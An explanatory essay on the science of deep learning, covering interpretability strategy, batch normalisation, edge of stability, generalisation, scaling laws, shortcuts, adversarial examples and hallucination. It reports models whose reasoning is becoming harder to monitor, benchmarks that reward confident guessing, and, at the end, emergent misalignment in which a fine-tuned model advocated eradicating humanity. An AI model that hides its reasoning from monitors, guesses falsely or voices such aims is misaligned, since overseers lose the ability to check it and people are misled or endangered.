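Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing a full account of large networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. Neel Nanda is the first author listed on both the announcement and the modular addition study. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and tests experimentally whether its methods help. An earlier post in the same series had reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

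Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with more basic research that describes models at other levels of detail.

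Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. AI systems have already misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and their written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A tool that detects some hidden reasoning now could be more useful than a complete theory that arrives too late. These reasons do not show that full understanding is impossible, and Cammarata argued in an essay two months earlier that its prospects had improved.

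The pragmatic approach makes failure easier to recognise. If an edit is supposed to change a model's rhyme, anyone can count how often it does. It is much harder to tell whether a graph of thousands of features has brought researchers closer to understanding a model, especially if many other graphs would fit equally well.

One argument for the ambitious approach is that people cannot test for things they have not thought of. Lindsey and colleagues argued in 2025 that guessing the right hypothesis is often the hardest step, and that methods with few built-in assumptions can reveal mechanisms nobody expected. They say several of their own findings surprised them. The pragmatic researchers can accept much of this, since they can also find hypotheses by reading text descriptions of a model's activations, which takes less work than tracing a circuit.

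The other argument for ambition, which is harder to answer, is that a successful intervention shows that a mechanism affects the output, but not that there are no others. This hardly matters to an engineer who can check whether a known fault has gone, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that finding no dangerous reasoning in a model with their methods would be only modest evidence of safety, because the methods could easily have missed it. Researchers could provide better evidence without explaining every neuron, but they would need to know that they had left out no important route to a dangerous action, and they cannot yet establish that for any large model.

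## Can theory explain why training succeeds?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was speaking at NIPS, a leading conference in the field, where he and Benjamin Recht accepted a prize for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi granted that alchemists had developed useful techniques, including ways of making glass, but said they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold.

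Rahimi and Recht clarified their position a few days later in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They mainly wanted better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists use to study complex systems, and were less concerned with adding mathematics. Their talk had described a training run that failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague then traced the failure to a setting of 0.999, which the new rounding turned into 1, making the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was an ordinary bug but stood by two other cases, in which adding numbers in a different order led gradient descent to a very different solution.

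In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the telescope before optics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, and LeCun compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

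The history LeCun cites is a good defence of using methods that nobody can yet explain, but Rahimi and Recht were not asking anyone to stop using such methods. That history does not address methods that work even though the accepted explanation for them is wrong. Batch normalisation, one of Rahimi's examples, was probably one of these.

### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a way to train deep networks much faster. During training, a batch-normalised network rescales each neuron's values over the current batch of examples:

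x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the neuron's values in the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, so the network can give the values a different scale or mean if that helps. Suppose a neuron's values for four photographs are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, so the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in the earlier layers adds 10 to all four values, the normalised values stay the same.

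Ioffe and Szegedy thought this stability was why the method worked. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which keep changing as those layers train. They called this change "internal covariate shift" and argued that it forces later layers to keep readjusting. With batch normalisation, their network matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one-fourteenth of the training steps. This was strong evidence that the method worked but much weaker evidence for their explanation, because the speed-up could have come from something else that the normalisation changed.

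In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation by reintroducing the instability. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, with it, and with random noise added after each normalisation step. The noise shifted and stretched the neurons' values by amounts that changed at every training step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in the network without normalisation, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalised network and much better than the one without normalisation. When the researchers added the same noise to the network without normalisation, it could not train at all.

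A defender of the original explanation could reply that the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried a definition closer to the original worry. For each layer, they calculated the gradient G before the earlier layers had updated and the gradient G′ afterwards, and measured the shift as

‖G − G′‖

If batch normalisation reduced the need to readjust, this difference should have been smaller with it, but it was often about the same or larger. A 25-layer network with no nonlinear steps had almost no shift without batch normalisation. With it, G and G′ were nearly unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

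Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. A gradient gives the slope at one point, and a training step relies on the slope staying roughly the same over the length of the step. On a smoother loss, training can safely take longer steps by using a higher learning rate. Early in training, they found that the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less along the direction of a step with batch normalisation than without it. Other ways of rescaling the values worked about as well, even though they made the layers' inputs shift more than in a network with no normalisation.

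*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) gives a rival account, which attributes the speed-up to separating the length of a neuron's weights from their direction. Doubling all the weights into a neuron doubles its values, but normalisation cancels the doubling, so only the direction of the weights affects the normalised result. Training can therefore adjust direction and scale separately.

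### The edge of stability

The claim about smoothness soon ran into a discovery about gradient descent itself. The simplest case is a loss with a single weight *x*:

L(x) = ax²/2

The number *a* is the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. The slope at *x* is *ax*, so a step with learning rate η gives

new x = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each step multiplies *x* by 1 − ηa. The best value of *x* is 0, and training approaches it only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. If *a* exceeds 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, and *x* jumps from side to side in ever larger swings. A learning rate of 0.02 gives a limit of 2/0.02 = 100. Starting from *x* = 1, curvatures just below and just above the limit give very different results:

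| Curvature | Multiplier | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 | −0.51 | 0.11 |
| 110 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 1.44 | −1.73 | 6.19 |

A network has many weights, so its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The sharpness is the greatest of these curvatures. Textbook theory recommends a learning rate η low enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks using all the training data at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. They found that the sharpness instead rose to about 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. From then on, the loss often rose from one step to the next but kept falling over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability.

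Training would be extremely slow if sharpness had to stay below the limit. When Cohen and colleagues trained one network with tiny steps, its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Gradient descent would have needed a learning rate below 0.0009 to stay stable throughout, and at least 16,622 steps to finish training. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is only 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

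They also showed that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness. They trained a network until its sharpness levelled off at a limit of 200, then cut the learning rate to raise the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit.

In the one-weight example, training diverges once the curvature crosses the limit. A second weight can prevent this. Suppose the curvature *a* is itself a weight that training can change. The slope of the loss with respect to *a* is x²/2, so each step lowers *a* by ηx²/2. If the learning rate η is 0.02, *a* starts at 101 and *x* starts at 0.1, the swings in *x* at first grow by about 2% a step and *a* barely changes. But the small reductions in *a* add up, and by the time the swings reach about 1.4, *a* is back at the limit of 100. It then falls to about 99 while the swings die away. Large swings therefore move the weights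 towards flatter regions, where the swings stop growing. Simon and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Alex Damian and colleagues with a general mathematical account of this effect, and report that later work predicts the path of the weights closely. Researchers still cannot explain why the sharpness of realistic networks tends to rise in the first place.

With the small batches that engineers normally use, *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the curvature along the current batch's gradient settles near 2/η, while the sharpness over the full dataset settles lower than it would in full-batch training. Momentum, a common technique in which each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one, also changes the limit. In full-batch training, the standard form of momentum raises the limit to 2(1 + β)/η, which is 190 for a learning rate of 0.02 and β = 0.9. According to *Momentum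 Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), momentum instead lowers the limit with small batches, to 2(1 − β)/η, or 10 in the same example.

#### Batch normalisation again

Cohen and colleagues used these findings to re-examine the claim that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother during training. In their full-batch experiments, the sharpness settled near 2/η with or without batch normalisation. They also pointed to a graph in Santurkar and colleagues' paper, from training with a learning rate of 0.1, in which the smoothness measure hovered around 2/η = 20 for the networks with and without batch normalisation. Another graph in that paper showed a large difference between the networks, but Santurkar and colleagues had measured smoothness over distances 30 times longer than the training steps. When Cohen and colleagues measured it over the actual step length,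 the difference disappeared.

The smoothness explanation may still hold in a weaker form. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the difference over longer distances might explain why batch-normalised networks tolerate higher learning rates. But they also found that the batch-normalised network trained faster even at the same learning rate, which the sharpness along its path does not explain.

Recent teaching texts disagree about why the method works. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still present internal covariate shift as the problem the method addresses. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) prefers the smoothness explanation, partly because it is easier to test, but calls the two explanations complementary. Calling them complementary is hard to reconcile with the noise experiment, in which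 training hardly suffered even though the shift got worse. The method worked throughout, and most engineers had adopted it before anyone tested the covariate shift explanation.

### Random labels and double descent

Why a trained network does well on new data is a separate question from why training lowers the loss on the training data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues illustrated this puzzle by replacing the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. Standard image classifiers learned the random labels almost perfectly. Since these labels had nothing to do with the pictures, the networks had memorised them and could do no better than chance on new photographs. With the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training data perfectly, but they classified most new photographs correctly.

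This is a problem for a family of classical guarantees that limit the error on new data to the training error plus a penalty for the model's flexibility. One standard measure of flexibility is how well the type of model can fit random labels. If it can fit them perfectly, the penalty is so large that the guarantee no longer limits the error on new data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that understanding deep learning would require rethinking generalisation.

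Double descent is a related surprise. According to classical statistics, as a model grows, its error on new data should fall at first and then rise as the model begins to fit chance patterns in the training data. In many experiments the error does rise, peaking around the size at which the model can only just fit every training example, but it falls again as the model gets larger. For instance, there is usually only one polynomial with ten coefficients that passes through ten given points, and it may swing wildly between them. With a thousand coefficients, infinitely many polynomials pass through the same points, and some of them are gentle curves.

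A small calculation shows how extra size can make memorising less harmful. Suppose one training label is wrong by 1, and a linear model absorbs the error using *k* irrelevant features, each randomly +1 or −1. The solution with the smallest weights gives every feature a weight of size 1/k, with signs chosen so that the contributions add up to 1 on that training example. On a new example the signs no longer line up, and most of the contributions cancel. What remains is typically about 1/√k:

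| Irrelevant features | Effect on the training example | Typical effect on a new example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

The model has memorised the wrong label in every case, but with 10,000 features this hardly affects its other predictions. The result depends on choosing small weights, which gradient descent does automatically in a linear model whose weights all start at zero.

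#### Wilson's reply

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this requires a new theory. He thinks it was a mistake to judge a model by everything it could represent, because what matters is which solutions it is biased toward. A designer can use a very flexible model with a mild bias toward simple solutions, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

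His running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of *x*:

loss = error on the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ²

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty on the coefficient of x¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty on the coefficient of *x*. The model uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson shows that a polynomial of degree 150 with this kind of penalty can fit pure noise exactly and still find sensible curves when the data have a pattern. He also reproduces double descent in a linear model. He reproduces part of the experiment with altered labels using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method. The model fits the incorrect CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still does reasonably well on new photographs.

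Wilson also gives a guarantee based on decades-old theory. For error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here *h* is the trained model and *n* is the number of training examples. P(h) is a weight given to each possible model before anyone sees the data, and simpler models can get more weight. If a trained network compresses to a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about 0.69C plus a small correction. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula.

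With the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 and 95% confidence, the formula gives these limits:

| Compressed size of the network | Largest possible gap between training error and true error |
|---|---|
| 2,000 bits | 12 percentage points |
| 10,000 bits | 26 percentage points |
| 144,000 bits (about 18 kilobytes) | 100 percentage points, so no guarantee |

The formula also distinguishes between the two kinds of network in the random-label experiment. Storing 50,000 random choices among ten labels takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them all cannot be compressed below roughly that size, and the formula gives no guarantee for it. A network that has found real regularities might be compressed much further. Wilson reports that versions of this method have produced meaningful guarantees for models with billions of parameters.

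Wilson's argument convincingly rebuts the claim that deep learning contradicts statistics. It explains success less completely, because researchers measure the compressed size after training. The formula guarantees that a highly compressible network with a low training error will generalise, but it does not explain why gradient descent finds such a network. He does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists features that still seem distinctive, such as networks' ability to learn their own representations of the data.

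### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues agree that deep learning tends to find simple solutions, but they ask how training produces this tendency. They expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would treat training much as physics treats motion. It would predict averages and totals, such as the loss or the sharpness, without tracking every weight.

Part of their evidence comes from simplified networks whose training researchers can work out exactly. A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear steps, so the whole network only multiplies its input by a series of matrices. In the smallest case, it multiplies the input by two weights in turn, and training has to make their product *u* equal a target *s*. If the weights start equal and the steps are tiny, then

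du/dt = 2u(s − u)

When *u* is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so it barely changes at first and then rises quickly. Suppose a task has two independent parts with targets of 4 and 1, and both products start at 0.001. The product for the stronger part gets halfway to its target at time 1.04, and the product for the weaker part does so at time 3.45. Larger linear networks also learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones, so this order of learning may be one source of the preference that Wilson relies on.

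Another source of evidence is the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, which have unlimited neurons in each layer and are often simpler to analyse than real networks. Infinitely wide networks come in two kinds, depending on how they scale their output. In "lazy" networks, each weight barely moves during training, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In "rich" networks, the neurons' responses change substantially, so the network learns new features.

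The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and lined up with the three directions that mattered. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. The theory explains why someone inspecting the second network for learned features would find very little.

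Many theorists assume that real networks roughly approximate infinite ones, as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. They say a general benefit of finite size would refute it, if that benefit could not be had any other way.

Simon and colleagues also point to similarities between differently built networks. Two image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. If such similarities are widespread, a theory might need only the features that all these systems share. But they also cite a 2026 study in which the apparent convergence depended heavily on how researchers measured similarity.

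### Hyperparameter transfer

The most practical success so far concerns hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The best learning rate for a small network is usually too high for a wide one. A neuron sums inputs from every neuron in the previous layer, so if each weight into it changes slightly in a helpful direction, the total change grows with that layer's width. A step that changes a sum of 100 terms by 0.1 would change a sum of 10,000 terms by 10.

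The theory of wide networks gives a rule for correcting this. It writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

where η₀ is a constant that engineers find by experiment, and the theory supplies the exponent *c* for each type of layer. It does the same for the random starting weights. Only one family of choices allows a very wide network to keep learning features without its values blowing up. With these choices, which researchers call the maximal update parameterisation, the best η₀ stays nearly the same as the network gets wider. Engineers can therefore tune a small, cheap model and use the result in a large one. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning cost about 7% as much as training the large model once.

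This answers part of the alchemy charge, because the exponents come from a calculation, which also explains why the uncorrected settings fail. But the calculation strictly applies only as the width goes to infinity, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why transfer works so well at practical widths. Engineers still have to find η₀ by trial and error.

### Scaling laws

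Nguyen, who treats prediction and explanation as separate criteria of scientific knowledge, counts infinite-width theory and scaling laws among the field's few predictive successes. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A common form for language models is

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that scaling cannot remove. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from small training runs and use them to forecast the loss of a much larger one. If α were 0.3, using ten times as many parameters would cut the part of the loss caused by limited model size by about half, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

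The forecasts can be accurate over many orders of magnitude, but the formula does not explain its exponents. Theorists have proposed that the exponents reflect the number of dimensions in which the data vary, the way networks pack many features into few neurons, or a mixture of common and rare skills in the task. They may also depend on the network's design and the training method. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably derive the exponents in advance for realistic networks, despite recent progress. Similarly, Kepler's laws let astronomers before Newton predict where a planet would be but did not explain why its orbit was an ellipse.

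#### The Kaplan and Hoffmann estimates

The lack of an explanation mattered when two famous estimates conflicted. Companies want to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. The computation for training is roughly C = 6ND operations, and minimising the loss formula for a given C gives

best N ∝ C^(β/(α + β))

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated an exponent of about 0.5. For a budget 100 times larger, the recommendations are far apart:

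| | Increase in model size | Increase in training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10 times | 10 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their estimate by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Chinchilla did better on most tests than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on far less text, using a similar amount of computation. This was good evidence that companies had been making their models too large for the amount of computation they used, but it did not show why Kaplan's experiments had given a different answer.

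Two papers in 2024 largely explained the difference. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attributed much of it to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, combined with the small size of their models. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which convert between tokens and the network's internal values. In a small model, these can be most of the total. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model with four layers and a width of 512 has about 26 million embedding parameters and 13 million others. With 64 layers and a width of 8,192, embedding parameters make up less than 1% of the total. Leaving them out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best size appears to grow faster than it does.

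Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected the method one step at a time. They found that it differed from Hoffmann's because Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the network's last layer, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and had not adjusted the optimiser's settings to the size of the model. With all three corrected, the results agreed closely with Hoffmann's. The way the learning rate falls during training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected as the cause, turned out not to be essential.

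This is close to what Rahimi and Recht had asked for. Controlled experiments were enough to show which estimate to trust, without anyone deriving the exponents from first principles. But relying on a fitted law without understanding it is risky. Kaplan's formula described his own training runs well, and nobody could tell from the fit that the exponent was partly a product of the experimental setup.

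### Objections to a theory of deep learning

Some researchers doubt that a general theory is possible or worth the effort, and Simon and colleagues reply to several of their arguments. One argument is that capable people have tried for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that many of the phenomena to explain appeared only with recent large models, that experiments are now quick and cheap, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This answer is reasonable, but they could give it equally well if the search were hopeless. The progress on learning rates and the edge of stability is better evidence that a theory is possible.

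Another objection is that the networks theorists can analyse are too simple to reveal much about large language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but they defend "local theories" of individual parts, such as the rule for scaling the learning rate, which engineers can use without a theory of the rest. Others object that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues want both, because a network's success depends on regularities in its data as well as on how it learns.

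A more recent objection is that AI systems will work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to suddenly solve the problem alone, and expect human experts to stay involved. They add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, unless they trust the systems to police each other. The forecast is the least secure of their answers because it depends on how quickly AI gets better at research, but the point about oversight would hold even if the forecast were wrong.

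Finally, critics say that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which they think is what matters. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning needs study at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. They think each can help the others. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activity, and a theory of training might establish when that assumption is true.

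They also describe mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on simple mathematical laws. They think this is natural, because meaningful categories are hard to express in mathematics. The description fits much of the work on circuits in language models, where researchers name features by looking at examples. It fits Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition less well, because they found a formula for the network's output, though that task was already mathematical. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics, in turn, could not answer questions about meaning by itself.

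## Can failures be traced to their causes?

Even a good theory of why training usually succeeds might not explain a particular failure. The cause could be the training data, the objective (the loss or reward that training improves), the optimisation that searches for good weights, the mechanism the network has learned, or the conditions in which the network is used.

A failure often depends on several causes at once. Suppose a classifier fails to recognize a cow on a beach. Nearly all the cows in its training photographs stood on grass, the loss function favored any rule that predicted the labels, gradient descent arrived at a rule that relied on grass, some neurons now respond to grass, and someone photographed a cow on sand. If any of these had been different, the classifier might have recognized the cow. People who ask for "the" cause usually want the one they could most easily change,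 which may be the training data for a developer and the choice of photographs for a user.

Each possible cause has its own test, in which an investigator changes one thing and keeps the rest the same:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Retrain with cows on many backgrounds | Objective, network design, amount of data |
| Objective | Retrain with a different loss or reward | Data, network design |
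| Optimisation | Retrain with another learning rate or random start | Data, objective |
| Learned mechanism | Alter an internal value of the trained network | Weights, input |
| Conditions of use | Alter the input or the instructions | The trained network |

The results are easy to misread. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can fail at different rates, so a single retrained network is weak evidence of a cause. A test can also miss a real cause. If a classifier recognises cows by either grass or fences, removing the grass from a photograph may not change its answer, just as fixing one problem did not get the applicant her loan when either of her two problems was enough for a refusal. Retraining a large language model is so expensive that researchers usually fine-tune it instead, training the finished model a little further on a small dataset.

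Conditions of use are also hard to specify in advance. Nguyen notes that nobody has a reliable general way to tell when an input is too unlike the training data for a network to handle.

### Shortcut learning

The classifier that recognises cows by grass is using a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut as a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, a link between the label and something irrelevant to the task. Some of these links exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when a signature appears mostly on pictures of one kind of bird. Better sampling would remove the signature link but not the water link. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) similarly notes that cows really do graze mostly on grass, and warns that even very large and varied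 datasets usually allow many shortcuts.

An invented example shows how to test this explanation. A training set has 1,000 cows, 950 of them on grass, and 1,000 camels, 950 of them on sand. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% right. It also gets 95% on new photographs collected in the same way, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. On photographs that show each animal equally often on grass and sand, its accuracy falls to 50%, which shows that it relies on the background. To show that the data caused this reliance, a researcher would retrain the classifier on balanced photographs, where the background no longer predicts the label, and check that it can now recognise a cow on a beach.

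It is less clear why networks rely on the background when the animal's shape would predict the label at least as well. *White Paper Assistance* (2021) mentions the proposal that networks are biased toward simple functions, but favours another, that they learn the statistically dominant features and then fail to learn the rest. The second proposal would be consistent with the linear networks that learn the strongest patterns first. Once the classifier has learned the rule about backgrounds, it gets only 100 of the 2,000 training photographs wrong, so little error remains to move its weights toward using shape. Both proposals are about optimisation, and a researcher can usually fix the data without deciding between them.

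But someone has to suspect the background first. *White Paper Assistance* notes that methods for removing shortcuts usually need extra supervision, such as information about which feature is misleading. All of these methods can miss a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed these errors to the data, though many researchers had regarded them as flaws in the networks. The group proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well but are invisible to people, and that small alterations can reverse these patterns.

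For a task with two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f(x) is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y f(x)] > 0

It is also non-robust if an attacker who may add any small change δ can make it disagree on average:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] < 0

If a feature's average agreement is 0.2 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on each photograph, the average falls to −0.3. A network that relies on this feature will do well on ordinary photographs and badly on altered ones.

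To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary photographs slightly until a trained classifier gave each one a different label, chosen at random. A picture of a dog might get the label "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with these new labels, which would look wrong to almost anyone. The new network correctly classified about 63% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned something from the alterations that also helps to identify real cats.

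In a second, harder version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would be systematically wrong about real dogs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that visible features predicted the new labels in this version too, but that relying on them would give wrong answers on ordinary photographs. The network still classified about 44% of those photographs correctly.

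This is unusually good evidence for a cause in the data, because the researchers predicted a strange result and got it by retraining. It does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed some that fooled one network but taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. An investigator has to examine individual examples to sort the two kinds, and the original experiment does not measure what share are bugs.

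*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible patterns should be called useful. If they were as useful as ordinary features, they should also help networks trained in other ways. The paper found them largely useless for methods that learn from pictures without labels, and so treats them as shortcuts specific to one kind of training. On this account, the training objective matters as well as the data. This seems compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, which showed only that the patterns help networks trained to predict labels.

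The usual defence, adversarial training, adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. Engineers were using it before Ilyas and colleagues offered their explanation, which helps to account for the method's main drawback. A network that stops using non-robust features loses some real information, so it tends to do slightly worse on ordinary photographs.

### False answers from language models

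Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation for such answers has two parts, one about pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) and one about what follows it.

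#### Why pretraining produces errors

The argument compares producing true statements with a seemingly easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. In its basic form, the central inequality is

err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the fraction of the model's statements that are false, V and E are the sets of valid and false statements, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The error rate on the judging task is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Half the statements in that task are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up.

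A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. If the model is well calibrated and misjudges 15% of statements, at least 2 × 0.15 − 0.005, or about 29%, of its answers will be false.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the judging task. A model that accepts a false statement gives it a noticeable probability, and so will sometimes produce it. A model that rejects true statements gives each of them very little probability. If it is well calibrated, the probability they should have had still goes to rejected statements, most of it to false ones.

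Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, which appears many times in the data.

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for every language model, because a model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know". Such a model would be badly calibrated, however, and ordinary pretraining pushes miscalibration (δ) towards zero. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. This appears to contradict Kalai and colleagues because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any difference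 from the correct answer, which would include "I don't know".

Some false answers have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", even though the question contained all the information it needed. Models process text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter, and the related model DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly by spelling the word out. An engineer who saw only the two wrong answers could not tell that one came from missing information and the other from the way the model handles text.

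#### Why guessing persists

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for a guess with confidence *p* is then

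p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*. "I don't know" always scores zero, so the penalty determines whether a guess is worthwhile:

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic proves that these tests reward guessing. The claim that they cause models to guess is separate and depends on how developers train the models. Kalai and colleagues argue for this claim but did not test it by retraining a model under different scoring. Human feedback is another possible cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, so training on their ratings can reward a model for making up an answer instead of admitting ignorance. If so, changing the benchmarks would not fix the whole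 problem.

Models could probably guess less than they do, since *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers are right. If models that compete on the same benchmarks guessed at very different rates, their shared incentive to guess could not fully explain the guessing. Measuring the effect of scoring would require varying only the penalty for wrong answers for one pretrained model.

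### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while none of the original model's were. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers advocated eradicating humanity or suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

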